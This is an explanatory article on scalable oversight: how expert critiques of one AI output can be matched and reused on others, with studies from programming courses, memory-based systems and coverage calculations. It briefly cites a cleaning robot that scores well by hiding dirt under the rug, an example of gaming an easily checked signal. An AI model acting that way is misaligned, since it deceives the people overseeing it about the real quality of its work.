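# Reusing past expert feedback to oversee similar AI outputs

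## What it means to reuse expert feedback

Feedback reuse means applying an expert's critique of one AI output to other outputs the expert has never reviewed. For example, after a doctor corrects a chatbot's answer, a program could find other answers with the same fault and attach the correction to them, or add the correction to the chatbot's instructions before it answers a similar question. The practice is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems reliably when their outputs are too numerous or too difficult for people to check directly.

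### More output than experts can read

The term scalable oversight goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The best measure of the robot's work would be the opinion of a user who had spent a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so training relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can do well on that signal by pushing the dirt under the rug. The paper therefore treats scalable oversight as the problem of how to use a limited amount of oversight. Later work put more weight on how hard a system's work is to supervise. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most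 of the relevant skills, and it counted critiques, along with labels and reward signals, as forms of supervision. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the problem to both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate.

Reusing feedback saves expert effort, but it can't help with an answer that no living expert can assess, because somebody had to be able to judge the first output. Quantity may be the more immediate problem, though. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. They studied code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period,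 human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 rate on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. The figures have different bases, but multiplying them gives results not far above one, which would mean reviewers were writing about as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. Fewer comments per line do not prove less attention, and Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only suggestive. They also say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

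The same disproportion exists in medicine. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT every day. If each of them received a single answer, all the responses physicians have reviewed so far would equal less than 2% of one day's answers. OpenAI turns the physicians' feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria, which is already a kind of reuse, since researchers can grade many responses against a rubric based on feedback on a few.

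### A pharmacist's correction, in four steps

The definitions in this section use an invented example. A woman tells a chatbot that her 74-year-old father has just learned he has type 2 diabetes. His eGFR, a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter, is 38. She asks how much metformin he should start on, and the chatbot replies with an ordinary starting dose.

A pharmacist who reviews this answer will object. In 2016 the American drug regulator required new labelling on metformin for patients with reduced kidney function (FDA, 2016). The Medical Letter, a bulletin on medicines, lists the limits: no metformin at an eGFR below 30, and a recommendation against starting it between 30 and 45. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) describes inaccurate and inconsistent dosing recommendations from language models for patients with kidney impairment. It is a case series,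 so it can establish that such errors happen but not how often. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) identifies overdosing as a cause of preventable drug reactions in older patients, especially those with poor kidney function.

**Recording.** The pharmacist writes, "Don't give a starting dose. I would not start metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45; tell her so and send her father back to his prescriber." This is a critique, a comment in words on what is wrong with an output, why it is wrong, or how to correct it. The system has to save the critique with the question, the faulty answer and the facts the pharmacist relied on, because "don't give a starting dose" is worthless advice without that context. Separating what concerns this one patient from what might hold for others can also help. *Learning from Supervision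 with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) does this by splitting each critique into a rationale for the question at hand and a reflection meant for similar questions. However, a language model wrote those critiques, and it sometimes persisted in its own misunderstanding even after receiving the correct answers. The experiment did not involve experts, though the format may well suit them.

The simplest thing to store is a case, which is a record of one reviewed output and its critique. The system may also draw a guideline from the case, which is a general rule such as "check the eGFR before suggesting a dose of metformin". Some papers borrow terms from psychology, calling a store of cases episodic memory and a store of guidelines semantic memory.

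Most of the difficulty lies in **matching** a past critique to the new cases it applies to. The scope of a critique is the set of inputs and outputs to which it applies. Model editing, which corrects particular facts or attitudes in a trained model, has a precise version of this idea. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true label the edit affects. If the edit is that Boris Johnson is the British prime minister, its scope includes rephrasings of the original and the question "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" Similar questions can fall outside the scope. For example, a correction about the class of one warship has no bearing on the same question about another ship. The scope of a critique also depends on the output. If a second answer to the daughter's question already warns about the eGFR, the pharmacist's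 remark doesn't apply to it.

A match is the system's decision that a stored critique applies to a new output, which amounts to a guess about the critique's scope. In SERAC, a system by Mitchell and colleagues, a separate small network makes this guess. Write g(z, x) for the network's estimate of the probability that a new input x falls within the scope of a stored edit z. SERAC picks the edit with the highest g and uses it if that value is at least 0.5; otherwise the original model answers as usual. The one of their two designs that needs less computation compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts close in meaning lie close together. The edits in their experiments came largely from existing datasets rather than from experts, so only the definition and the mechanism carry over to the pharmacist.

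Suppose two more people write in. A man of 68 with a new diagnosis and an eGFR of 41 asks what dose to begin with, and the chatbot again names one. The stored critique applies to this answer. A woman who has taken metformin for six years reports that her eGFR has just dropped to 41 and asks whether her dose is still right. Her message mentions the same drug, test and number, so an embedding may well place it next to the man's. But for patients already on the drug, The Medical Letter advises assessing the benefits and risks of continuing, which is different from advising them not to start. Attaching the pharmacist's critique to the chatbot's answer to her would be a wrong application, a match in which the critique does not apply, and could lead her to stop a medicine she needs.

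The system can now apply the critique to the 68-year-old man's case by flagging the chatbot's answer or by having the chatbot write a new one. Either way, the critique needs some adapting so that he doesn't receive a reply about somebody's father with an eGFR of 38.

This procedure has a precursor in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI from the 1980s that solves new problems by adapting solutions to old ones. According to the *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025), Aamodt and Plaza gave it a standard cycle in 1994: retrieve a relevant case, reuse its knowledge, revise the proposed solution to suit the new problem, and retain the result as a new case. The last step needs care here, because if the system files the man's answer as a reviewed case, it records a machine's guess as a pharmacist's judgment, and later matches will build on it. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement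 Learning*, a survey of methods that improve models through feedback in words, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that poor memories propagate mistakes and that outdated ones mislead.

### Where feedback is kept and where it acts

A critique can be stored as text, in cases or guidelines, or in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between token-level memory, which holds readable units such as text, and parametric memory, which is held in the weights. The form of storage determines how feedback is matched to a new output. With cases, a search picks out the few that resemble the output, and anyone can look up which ones it picked. With guidelines, there may be no search. Databricks' *MemAlign*, a tool that stores experts' comments as both cases and guidelines, retrieves only the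 most relevant cases but gives the model every guideline each time, so the model itself has to work out which guidelines apply. With weights, the matching becomes part of the model's general behaviour, and training can spread a piece of feedback to prompts where it does not belong, as *RLVF* (2024) found for several existing methods.

Feedback stored as text is also easier to correct. If the limits for metformin change, someone can delete the pharmacist's case or rewrite the guideline, whereas a trained model has no such entry to delete. But a guideline is reliable only if it generalises the feedback correctly. "Check the eGFR before suggesting a dose of metformin" stays close to what the pharmacist wrote, while "Check kidney function before suggesting a dose of any drug" applies to many more answers but goes beyond what she wrote.

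Stored feedback can guide either the model that writes the output or an LLM judge, a language model that grades or criticises another model's output. MemAlign was first applied to judges. In an example from Databricks, a judge approves a database query because its syntax is correct, but an expert rejects it because it draws on raw tables and bypasses the company's certified version of the data. The expert's comment then informs the judge's later verdicts. In a subsequent post, Databricks describes using the same kind of memory to guide an agent that does the work itself. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), the model that writes the output lists its memory files before answering, chooses the relevant ones by name, and reads them into its context, a process that does not depend on who wrote the feedback.

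Giving expert feedback to the writer can prevent a fault, which is better than catching it, but unlike giving the feedback to a judge, it produces no verdict, so someone still has to check whether the new answer followed the correction. If the writer misapplies the feedback, the advice that a patient reads changes, whereas a judge that misapplies it rejects a sound answer, and an expert who reviews the rejection can overturn it.

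Reusing expert feedback differs from asking a model for a fresh critique of every output, which is an older and better-known approach. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that human labellers identified about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had model-written critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) reported that raters preferred a model's critiques of code to those of paid contractors in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors, though the model also invented bugs. A fresh critique addresses the output in question but relies on the model's judgement, while a reused one relies on an expert's judgement of a different output. Reuse therefore typically fails when a remark that was correct about the earlier output doesn't apply to the new one.

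### How much reuse can cover

Coverage is the share of all outputs that receive a correct expert judgement, directly or by reuse. Let a system produce N outputs, of which experts review n. Of the outputs they do not review, let q be the share that the system matches to a stored critique, and let p be the share of those matches that are correct. Then, if the experts' own reviews are correct,

coverage = n/N + (1 − n/N)qp

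wrong applications, as a share of all outputs = (1 − n/N)q(1 − p)

Suppose pharmacists review 500 of 10,000 answers about medicines, with q = 0.4 and p = 0.9 (these numbers are also invented). The system makes 3,800 matches among the remaining 9,500 answers, of which 3,420 are right and 380 are wrong. Coverage rises from 5% to 39.2%, and each review yields almost seven further correct judgements on average. The wrong matches amount to 3.8% of all answers. The other 5,700 answers get no judgement, and it would be a mistake to treat the absence of a match as approval.

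The formula can overstate coverage because it counts an answer as covered once a critique correctly applies to it, even if the answer has other problems. The pharmacist's critique, for example, covers kidney function but not whether the same answer overlooks a dangerous interaction with another drug. An expert who read the full answer might have caught both. The formula also takes p as given, but in practice experts have to check a sample of the matches to estimate it.

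Raising q also tends to lower p, because a system can nearly always match more outputs by accepting looser resemblances, and the additional matches tend to be worse. Suppose that loosening the rule raises q to 0.6 and lowers p to 0.7. Coverage rises to 44.9%, which would look like an improvement to a developer who checked nothing else. But wrong applications rise from 380 to 1,710, and only 570 of the 1,900 extra matches are right.

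## Spreading one reviewer's comment across similar work, from 2013

Much of the technique behind feedback reuse comes from large programming courses, where teachers had thousands of answers to the same exercise and too little time to comment on each. Students wrote these answers, not an AI system, but the teachers had the same problem as the pharmacist. A computer can run a program and check what it does, which it can't do with an answer about metformin, so researchers could test some of their matches instead of only estimating them.

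### Many programs, few common mistakes

In autumn 2011, more than 120,000 people registered for Stanford's online machine learning course. Those who did the homework submitted just over a million programs for 42 exercises. In the 2013 paper *Syntactic and Functional Variability of a Million Code Submissions*, Huang, Piech and colleagues measured how much those programs differed.

The course ran every submission through unit tests, which feed a program fixed inputs and record its outputs. Huang and colleagues first grouped programs that produced exactly the same outputs, right or wrong. One exercise, on fitting a line to data using gradient descent, had over 40,000 submissions. The largest group held the 28,605 correct ones, and only 15 other groups contained 100 or more submissions, so a few comments would have covered most of the class. In almost all of the 42 exercises, comments on the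 50 most common outputs would have reached at least 90% of students, counting a student as reached only if every program they submitted for the exercise was in a commented group.

The short exercises probably explain much of this. The average program had about 16 lines, which leaves few places for mistakes, and students who share a misconception tend to make mistakes in the same place. The 90% is also less impressive than it sounds, because it includes students who got the exercise right on the first attempt and only needed to be told so.

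The remaining students are much harder to reach. In the gradient descent exercise, over 1,000 distinct outputs, about 95% of the total, each came from ten or fewer submissions. Even an exercise that asked only for a 5 × 5 identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) produced 217 different wrong results. After the first few dozen comments, each additional comment helps very few students, and when 90% of an exercise's students had been reached, 1,000 to 2,000 typically still had not.

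Outputs also don't reliably show what a student has misunderstood, because different misconceptions can produce the same wrong number and one misconception can produce several. Nor do they distinguish a clumsy program from an elegant one if both give the right answer. Huang and colleagues therefore compared the structure of the programs as well. They turned each program into an abstract syntax tree, a branching diagram in which, for example, a loop is a branch and the instructions inside it are smaller branches. Matching identical trees helped little, since the million submissions contained more than half a million distinct trees. For the gradient descent exercise, comments on the 30 most common trees would have reached under 16% of the students.

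To solve this, Huang and colleagues used tree edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and changes that turns one tree into another. Changing a loop's starting value from 0 to 1, for instance, is one edit. They linked all programs within five edits of each other, which produced visible clusters, and proposed that a comment on one program could be applied to others in its cluster. Programs within about ten edits of each other usually gave the same test outputs. Beyond that, distance was almost useless for predicting behaviour, because programs that do the same thing can have very different structures. Even a single edit can separate a correct program from a faulty one. No teacher wrote comments for this study, so it shows how widely comments might be shared but not whether they would suit the other programs.

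*OverCode* (Glassman, Scott and colleagues, 2015) showed such groups to actual reviewers. Its tool removes differences that don't matter before it compares programs. It runs each program and records the values that every variable takes. If one student's "total" and another's "result" take the same values in the same order, the tool gives both variables the name that most students chose. Programs that now look alike go into one stack, and the reviewer reads one representative of each stack. Reviewers can also decide that other differences are trivial and merge stacks by writing rules, such as one that treats y*x and x*y as equivalent.

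In one experiment, twelve people, nine of whom had graded code before, had 15 minutes per exercise to identify the five strategies students used most often and comment on each. Hardesty (2015), in *System clusters similar student programs together, so instructors can identify broad trends*, reports that on the hardest of three exercises, OverCode users' comments applied to about 45% of student responses, against about 9% for people who read the programs one at a time. On the easiest exercise, both groups reached about half. The easy programs were so repetitive that reviewers would see the common lines with or without OverCode, whereas the largest stack on the hard exercise held only 22 of 1,433 programs, and reviewers had to merge stacks to make progress.

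The gap on the hard exercise is wide, but only four participants used each interface for it, as Glassman (2016) reports in *Clustering and Visualizing Solution Variation in Massive Programming Classes*. Glassman counted a comment as relevant to every program that contained the lines of code it addressed, and nobody checked whether the comment was right for each of those programs, so the 45% is not coverage in the sense used in the previous section. All the programs had already passed the tests, so the comments were about style and method more than errors.

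Glassman also describes a version of the tool, GroverCode, that nine instructors used to grade real exams at MIT in spring 2016. A grade for one correct program applied to its whole stack. On a short midterm question, 182 correct programs fell into 40 stacks, and 151 of them shared a stack with at least one other program. The last two questions of the final exam called for programs of 40 to 50 lines, and no two of the 28 correct answers shared a stack, so grouping saved the instructors no work. The instructors graded every incorrect program individually, because the developers thought their method of stacking those was too experimental for real grades. About 200 students took the course, and a larger class would have produced more duplicates. But long answers to an open question will mostly end up in separate stacks, as they did on the final exam, unless the matching can identify the same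 mistake in answers written differently.

### Matching the mistake

*Using Case-Based Reasoning to Automatically Generate High-Quality Feedback for Programming Exercises* (Kyrilov, 2016) proposes matching students' programs by their mistakes. Each case is a pair (P, F), where P is an incorrect program and F is an instructor's comment on it. Two programs are "similarly incorrect" if they contain the same bugs. When another student's program is similarly incorrect to P, the system gives that student F unchanged, since a comment that corrects a bug in one program should correct the same bug in the other.

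Needing the same remark is quite different from having similar text. One student may write a loop that counts upwards and another a loop that goes through a list item by item, and both may forget the last item. Their programs share few lines but need the same remark. Two other students may hand in programs that differ only by a single mistaken character, so only one of them needs a remark about it.

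To see whether the idea was feasible, Kyrilov hand-sorted the incorrect submissions to five exercises from an undergraduate course. The 320 programs fell into 41 groups, so 41 comments could in principle have covered them all. Kyrilov expected the number of groups to depend on the exercise and not on class size, which would save reviewers an enormous amount of work in an online course. The Stanford data, with over 1,000 distinct outputs for one exercise, give some reason to doubt this, but they are inconclusive because one bug may produce many outputs.

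The definition describes a good match but not how a computer could find one. Kyrilov first treated two programs as similarly incorrect if they failed exactly the same tests, but this produced many false matches and missed many true ones. The full system did not yet exist, though its design includes a sensible precaution against storing bad feedback. If a student keeps failing after receiving a reused comment, an instructor writes a new one, and the system saves it as a case only after the student has submitted a correct program. A correct program is weak evidence that the comment helped, since the student may have solved the problem some other way, but a chatbot usually gets even less evidence from a patient.

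In *Writing Reusable Code Feedback at Scale with Mixed-Initiative Program Synthesis* (2017), Head, Glassman and colleagues found an approximate way for a computer to tell whether two programs share a bug: they probably do if the same repair fixes both. They built two tools on this principle, MistakeBrowser and FixPropagator.

MistakeBrowser uses records from earlier classes, in which many students first submitted an incorrect program and later a correct one. Its Refazer component compares the two versions and derives a code transformation, which is a rule for rewriting part of a syntax tree. The rule has to be general enough to work on other students' code. If a student repaired a loop by changing range(0, n) to range(1, n), the rule might change any range that starts at 0 to start at 1, whatever its end. The rule has blanks in place of names that differ between students.

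The tool then takes each incorrect program x and tries the stored transformations t₁, t₂, … in turn. It places x in the group of the first transformation for which

tᵢ(x) passes every test.

A teacher opens a group, sees each program with the proposed repair marked in colour, and writes one comment for all of them, such as a reminder to check where the loop begins. Head and colleagues envisage the tool then staying connected to the course's automatic grader. When a new student submitted an incorrect program that one of these transformations repairs, the grader would show the student the teacher's comment. The student wouldn't need to see the repair, which is useful because the repair is often ugly.

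FixPropagator needs no past records. The teacher picks one incorrect program, repairs it by hand and writes a comment. The tool derives several transformations from this example, some narrower and some broader, and tries them on every program that has no comment yet. When a transformation makes a program pass the tests, the tool shows the teacher the suggested repair and the original comment, and the teacher can accept or change either. If the teacher changes the repair, the tool uses it as a new example to derive more transformations.

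Head and colleagues tested both tools with seventeen current and former members of the teaching staff of an introductory course at Berkeley, whose average age was about 20. They knew the course well but were not experts in the way a senior pharmacist is. Nine of them used MistakeBrowser for 40 minutes each and saw on average three groups with 145 programs in total. They judged that most programs in a group usually shared a misconception. This was more consistent when the tool also required the programs to give the same output on the first test they failed. Seven of the nine preferred this stricter version, although it produced an average of 198 groups per exercise instead of 134.

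The same teachers rejected 19% of the repairs. One exercise asked for the product of the first n terms of a sequence, and some students had multiplied only the terms from 1 to n − 1. Refazer changed the loop to run from 2 to n. This is still wrong because it drops the first term, but it passed because the first term was 1 in every test. A match of this kind is only as reliable as the tests used to check it. In another group, half the submissions turned out to have one mistake and half a different one, again because the tests did not expose a second bug.

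The FixPropagator study is more informative about comments. Head and colleagues tested the tool with eight teachers but lost part of the data for two when the software failed. In half an hour, the other six repaired a median of 10 programs from scratch and 3 more by editing suggestions. From these repairs, the tool fixed a median of 201 other programs, some of them in the 40 minutes after the session. The ratio is striking, but the researchers had chosen programs that Refazer could already repair when trained on students' own fixes, and the teachers had time to look at only a small part of the 201.

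Among the suggestions the teachers did look at, the code repairs needed editing less often than the comments. The median teacher reused 17 repairs unchanged and edited 3, but reused 11 comments unchanged and edited 6. Most teachers rated the suggested repairs as acceptable nearly always, and the suggested comments as accurate about 75% of the time. Some comments mentioned details that only the first student's program had. One teacher wrote, "Your starting value of z should be a function, not an int," which would make no sense to a student whose program has no variable called z. Tests had filtered out repairs that didn't work, but nothing checked the comments until a teacher read them. AI output in ordinary prose usually has no equivalent of these tests, so the 75% figure is probably the better guide to how accurate unreviewed reuse would be.

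Head and colleagues did not ask students whether the comments helped. *ProtoTransformer* (2021) had a larger trial that year in Code in Place, Stanford's free online introduction to programming. It uses meta-learning, which means the model trains on many earlier exercises so that it needs only a few examples for a new one. Teaching staff label a small number of programs with the feedback that applies to them. The system converts each program into an embedding and averages the embeddings that share a label. A new program then receives the label whose average is nearest to its own embedding. Like SERAC, the system applies staff feedback to new cases by similarity, but its embeddings have been trained so that programs with the same fault lie close together, and a match no longer requires a working repair.

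The system gave feedback on 16,000 answers to a diagnostic exam. Students had previously assessed their own answers and received no feedback. In a survey, 1,096 students who had received 15,134 pieces of feedback between them agreed with 97.9% of these and rated their usefulness at 4.6 out of 5. This is by far the largest field result for reused comments on student code described here, and it suggests that the recipients did not find the feedback badly wrong. It doesn't establish that 97.9% of the feedback was right, because a beginner who has just made a mistake is poorly placed to spot an error in a confident explanation of it and can't easily tell what the explanation has left out. The students who replied may also have been more satisfied than those who didn't. The feedback had no effect on grades, which limited the harm a wrongly applied comment could do.

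### Correcting the comments an AI writes

By 2025 a language model could write a comment on every student's program in moments, but somebody had to find out which comments were wrong. *REVA* (Tang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this. GPT-4o drafts a comment on each program, an instructor reviews the drafts, and the tool carries the instructor's revisions over to later drafts. The reviewed output now comes from an AI system, and the person correcting it has teaching experience.

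Before building it, they watched 20 instructors work with a simpler tool and collected 107 edits to AI-written comments. Instructors changed the level of detail in 55 of the edits, often by cutting, added an issue the model had missed in 41, and added encouragement in 42. Some edits did more than one of these. The edits vary widely in scope. An instructor who wants shorter comments probably wants them for the whole class, while "you have forgotten the return statement" applies only to programs without one.

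REVA deals with this by splitting a revision into parts. Suppose an instructor notices that a program never returns its result and that the draft comment doesn't mention this. She marks the code, and the model proposes a revised comment. Once she accepts it, a language model extracts the purpose of the revision (mention the missing return statement), the pattern in the code that called for it, and the faulty pattern in the original comment. The tool then searches the remaining program-comment pairs for those that show both patterns, rewrites their comments for the same purpose, and moves the pairs forward in the queue. Because a pair must show both patterns, the tool should leave alone a comment that already mentions the missing return. The instructor sees each rewritten passage marked in the text and accepts or rejects it before anything goes to a student.

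Twelve instructors tried REVA in a laboratory. Each spent 20 minutes with the full tool and 20 minutes with a version that lacked its two main features, spreading revisions and filtering the queue by a problem the instructor has pointed out. They approved 475 comments with the two versions, and two researchers graded a sample of 89. For each comment, the researchers recorded how many of the misconceptions in the program it covered (recall) and how many of the misconceptions it named were really there (precision). They also gave it an overall mark of −1 for incorrect, 0 for shallow or 1 for comprehensive.

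Tang and colleagues report means and standard deviations but no standardised effect sizes. The last column of the table gives these, calculated as each difference divided by the pooled standard deviation. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Without the two features | With REVA | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of misconceptions | 0.55 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
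| Precision | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Overall mark (−1 to 1) | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Revisions per instructor | 26 | 44 | 1.4 |
| Seconds before the first action on a comment | 30 | 19 | 0.9 |
| Seconds per comment in total | 89 | 80 | 0.15 |

The instructors produced clearly better comments but hardly more of them, an average of 20.7 against 18.9. This is unsurprising, because REVA requires a human decision on every comment. Instructors don't have to notice and type the same correction ten times, and they seem to have spent the time saved on further corrections. The tool raises the quality of the reviews but does little to raise coverage, in the earlier formula, above n/N, the share that experts review directly.

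The estimated effect sizes are rough because they come from only twelve instructors and 89 graded comments, and the statistical tests appear to treat comments by the same instructor as independent. Instructors had both new features or neither, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from spreading revisions and how much from the sorted queue. The study also doesn't report how many suggested revisions the instructors rejected, which is needed to estimate how often REVA would make mistakes if nobody checked its suggestions.

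A subtler risk is that a reviewer who reads mainly where the tool suggests revisions will be slower to find a mistake that nobody has corrected before, and the method depends on somebody finding those mistakes. In interviews, one participant liked not having to go through each program entirely to find a recurring error, and another began to use the suggested revisions as a guide to where problems might be. This is efficient when the suggestions are right and complete. Recall went up in the researchers' grading, which counts against the worry to some extent, but the exercises were short and the same few errors kept coming back.

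### Carrying a correction through one document

A correction can also make other parts of the same output wrong. If someone changes a quantity on an invoice that a model has drafted, the subtotal, tax and total must change too, although they were not wrong before. A search for passages similar to the corrected one would not find these figures because they do not resemble it, so the model has to work out which parts of the document depend on the corrected part.

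*What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) tests how well language models do this. In its benchmark, a model builds up a structured record, such as an itinerary, invoice or project schedule, over a conversation. In one example, a user plans a trip that begins on 14 May, with a flight two days after the start, a hotel from the third day and a reminder to call the hotel one day before check-in. The user then moves the start to 17 May and says nothing else. A correct revision moves the flight, the check-in and the reminder three days later, although the reminder depends on the start only through the check-in. It leaves anything that doesn't depend on the start unchanged.

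The language model GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and the requests for changes, so no expert critiques were involved. A second model drafted the revisions, and one human annotator decided the correct versions, changing 23 of the 150 items. The results therefore show how well a model can follow a correction through, whoever made it, but not whether a specialist's prose critique would carry over equally well.

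On 120 test items, six small and mid-sized models made all the right changes and no wrong ones in 68.3% to 93.0% of cases at the first attempt. They did worse when they could see the record but not the conversation behind it. The best model fell from 93.0% to 90.7%, and another fell from 90.3% to 81.7%. For example, the record contains the date of the flight, but not that the user wanted it two days after the start.

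Kikuta divides the errors into missed edits, excessive edits (changes to something that should have stayed the same) and wrong values. For most methods, missed edits were the majority of errors, so the models tended to apply a correction too narrowly rather than too widely. The balance depends heavily on how the system decides what to change. In a further experiment, Kikuta had each model produce several revisions of the same record and combined them by different rules. When the system made only the changes that appeared in every version, nearly every remaining error was a missed edit, and the share of fully correct records fell by 13 to 21 percentage points. When it made any change that appeared in at least one version, it introduced many excessive edits. This is the same trade-off between q and p, within a single document. Asking the model to pick the best complete version worked better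 than either rule and raised the share of correct records by 3 to 12.5 points, but took several times as much computation.

The benchmark's records have at most about 100 entries, and Kikuta designed each request to have only one correct outcome. In a long report, people might well disagree about which other paragraphs a correction affects. Kikuta describes other work from 2026 that deals with running text. For example, the benchmark EditPropBench tests whether a model that changes one fact in a scientific manuscript also updates the claims that depend on it.

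For invoices and other documents where a single error is serious, Kikuta suggests showing the user every proposed change and making only those the user approves. Nobody has tested this yet. It should work well against excessive edits, which the user could see and reject. A missed edit would not be on the list, though, so the user would have to reread the rest of the document to find it.

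## Memories of corrections beside an unchanged language model, 2021 to 2026

In REVA, an instructor approved every reused correction before a student saw it. In another line of work, researchers omit this check and store past corrections beside a language model whose weights stay fixed. When a new request resembles an old one, a program retrieves the old correction and gives it to the model with the request. This avoids retraining, which is expensive and can change a model's behaviour unpredictably, but nobody catches a misapplied correction before it reaches the user.

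Two early systems, FBNet (December 2021) and MemPrompt (January 2022), ran on models that are now obsolete. The systems of 2025 and 2026 still use the same basic design, a table of past mistakes with the corrections attached.

### FBNet: a second model makes the repair

In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) built FBNet around proScript, a model that writes scripts for everyday goals. A script lists the steps needed to reach a goal and the order in which they must happen. Some steps, such as putting on the left sock and the right sock, can come in any order. The scripts were usually well formed but contained commonsense mistakes. The researchers wrote feedback on 30 of them by hand and found about two mistakes in each, often of the same kind, such as writing on a sheet of paper before finding it.

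Suppose a user asks for a script for seeing an alligator. proScript lists driving to the zoo and getting into the car as steps that can happen in either order, and the user objects that you have to get into a car before driving it. FBNet stores the faulty script with this objection. Later, another user asks how to visit an aquarium, and proScript makes the same mistake. FBNet turns the new script into an embedding and searches for a stored script with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. If it finds one, it passes the new script and the old objection to a second model, the corrector, but doesn't pass the objection to proScript. The corrector predicts a single edit, which here places getting into the car before driving to the aquarium, and an ordinary program applies it.

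The search compares whole scripts, although each objection concerns only one error. FBNet therefore relies on similar scripts having similar errors. This is plausible when one fixed model writes them all, but two scripts can share nearly every step even if only one has them in the wrong order.

To teach the corrector to turn a general remark into a specific edit, Tandon and colleagues collected 1,542 examples from crowd workers and used 843 of them for training. The workers compared proScript's script with a reference script, picked out one serious error and explained it as they would to a five-year-old. Asking for such an explanation was clever because it produces remarks that apply to more than one script. For a script in which someone irons a shirt while wearing it, one worker explained that a hot iron burns you through your clothes. That remark is far more reusable than "remove step 1".

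When the corrector received the right remark for a script, it predicted exactly the reference edit in 38% of cases, compared with 3.5% for a model trained without any remarks. Exact match is a harsh measure. About half of 50 sampled failures were acceptable repairs, so the real success rate may be nearer 70%. With a remark from an unrelated script, accuracy fell to 3%. That is hardly different from 3.5%, and exact match doesn't measure how much damage a wrong edit does, so these results give little support to Tandon and colleagues' conclusion that no feedback is better than misleading feedback.

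These figures show that the corrector could use feedback on a script to fix that same script. To test whether it could reuse feedback on similar scripts, the researchers took 72 of the test scripts and altered each one so that the same edit would still repair it. About a fifth of the alterations swapped in a synonym, such as "carton" for "box". The rest changed the situation to an analogous one, such as from a bus to a train or from lifting blinds to opening an oven door. The researchers then randomly mixed the altered scripts with original ones and ran them through FBNet one at a time, adding feedback to the memory after each.

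On the 72 altered scripts, the model without feedback found the exact edit in 6.9% of cases (about 5 scripts), FBNet with retrieved feedback in 16.7% (about 12), and FBNet with the right feedback supplied directly in 22.2% (about 16). Retrieved feedback therefore added about 10 percentage points, a difference of only about seven scripts. The system is known for this gain, although the paper's abstract puts it at up to 7 points. The number of correct repairs also grew as the memory filled up, while the model without feedback didn't improve.

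Retrieval achieved more than half of the improvement that perfect matching would have, which was encouraging for a first attempt with such a simple search. But the researchers had made sure that the stream contained a closely related script for every altered one, so the experiment provides little evidence about q, the share of outputs that would have a match in ordinary use.

Crowd workers gave the feedback, which concerned things almost any adult knows. Tandon and colleagues doubted that the method would suit specialised fields, because the corrector needs training examples, which are hard to collect when only experts can write them. Their workers earned $15 an hour and took about two minutes per script. Several hundred examples from pharmacists would cost considerably more.

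### MemPrompt: correcting a misread request

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) dropped the trained corrector. It used GPT-3, a large OpenAI model that could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Some of the examples showed a question with a clarification, then an answer that took the clarification into account. These examples were enough to make GPT-3 respond to new clarifications too.

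MemPrompt also lets the user correct how the model interpreted a question, instead of correcting the answer. People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they are in a poor position to correct it, but they do know what they meant. The model therefore states its interpretation along with its answer. In the paper's main example, a user asks what word is similar to "good", and GPT-3 replies that the homophone of "good" is "wood". The user can see from the word "homophone" that GPT-3 misunderstood the question. The user explains that "similar to" means having a similar meaning, and the program stores this explanation with the question. When somebody later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the program finds the earlier question and attaches its explanation to the new one, and GPT-3 answers that the synonym of "surprised" is "amazed".

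Madaan and colleagues see it as an advantage that users don't have to be experts, but this also makes their experiment weak evidence about expert critiques. Users are the authority on what they meant by "similar", and a stored clarification only has to carry over that intention. The pharmacist's correction is about what is safe for a patient, and whether it holds for the next patient depends on medical facts that may not appear in either question.

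The researchers simulated all users in the experiments with the datasets' labels. When GPT-3 misread a request, a program supplied the correct reading with a fixed probability, to imitate people who don't report every error. Lower probabilities slowed the improvement, but accuracy caught up as the memory filled.

The table gives accuracy in percent. For the two word tasks, this is the share of requests the model interpreted correctly, which correlated almost perfectly with correct answers. The middle column shows results for a simpler alternative that fits as many recent corrections as possible into every prompt. The researchers didn't try it on moral judgements because the examples were too long.

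| Task | No memory | Recent corrections in every prompt | MemPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word relations, such as synonyms and homophones | 37 | 80 | 98 |
| Unscrambling words | 77 | 91 | 90 |
| Moral judgements, with a category as feedback | 48.3 | – | 60.0 |
| Moral judgements, with a sentence as feedback | 34.4 | – | 45.2 |

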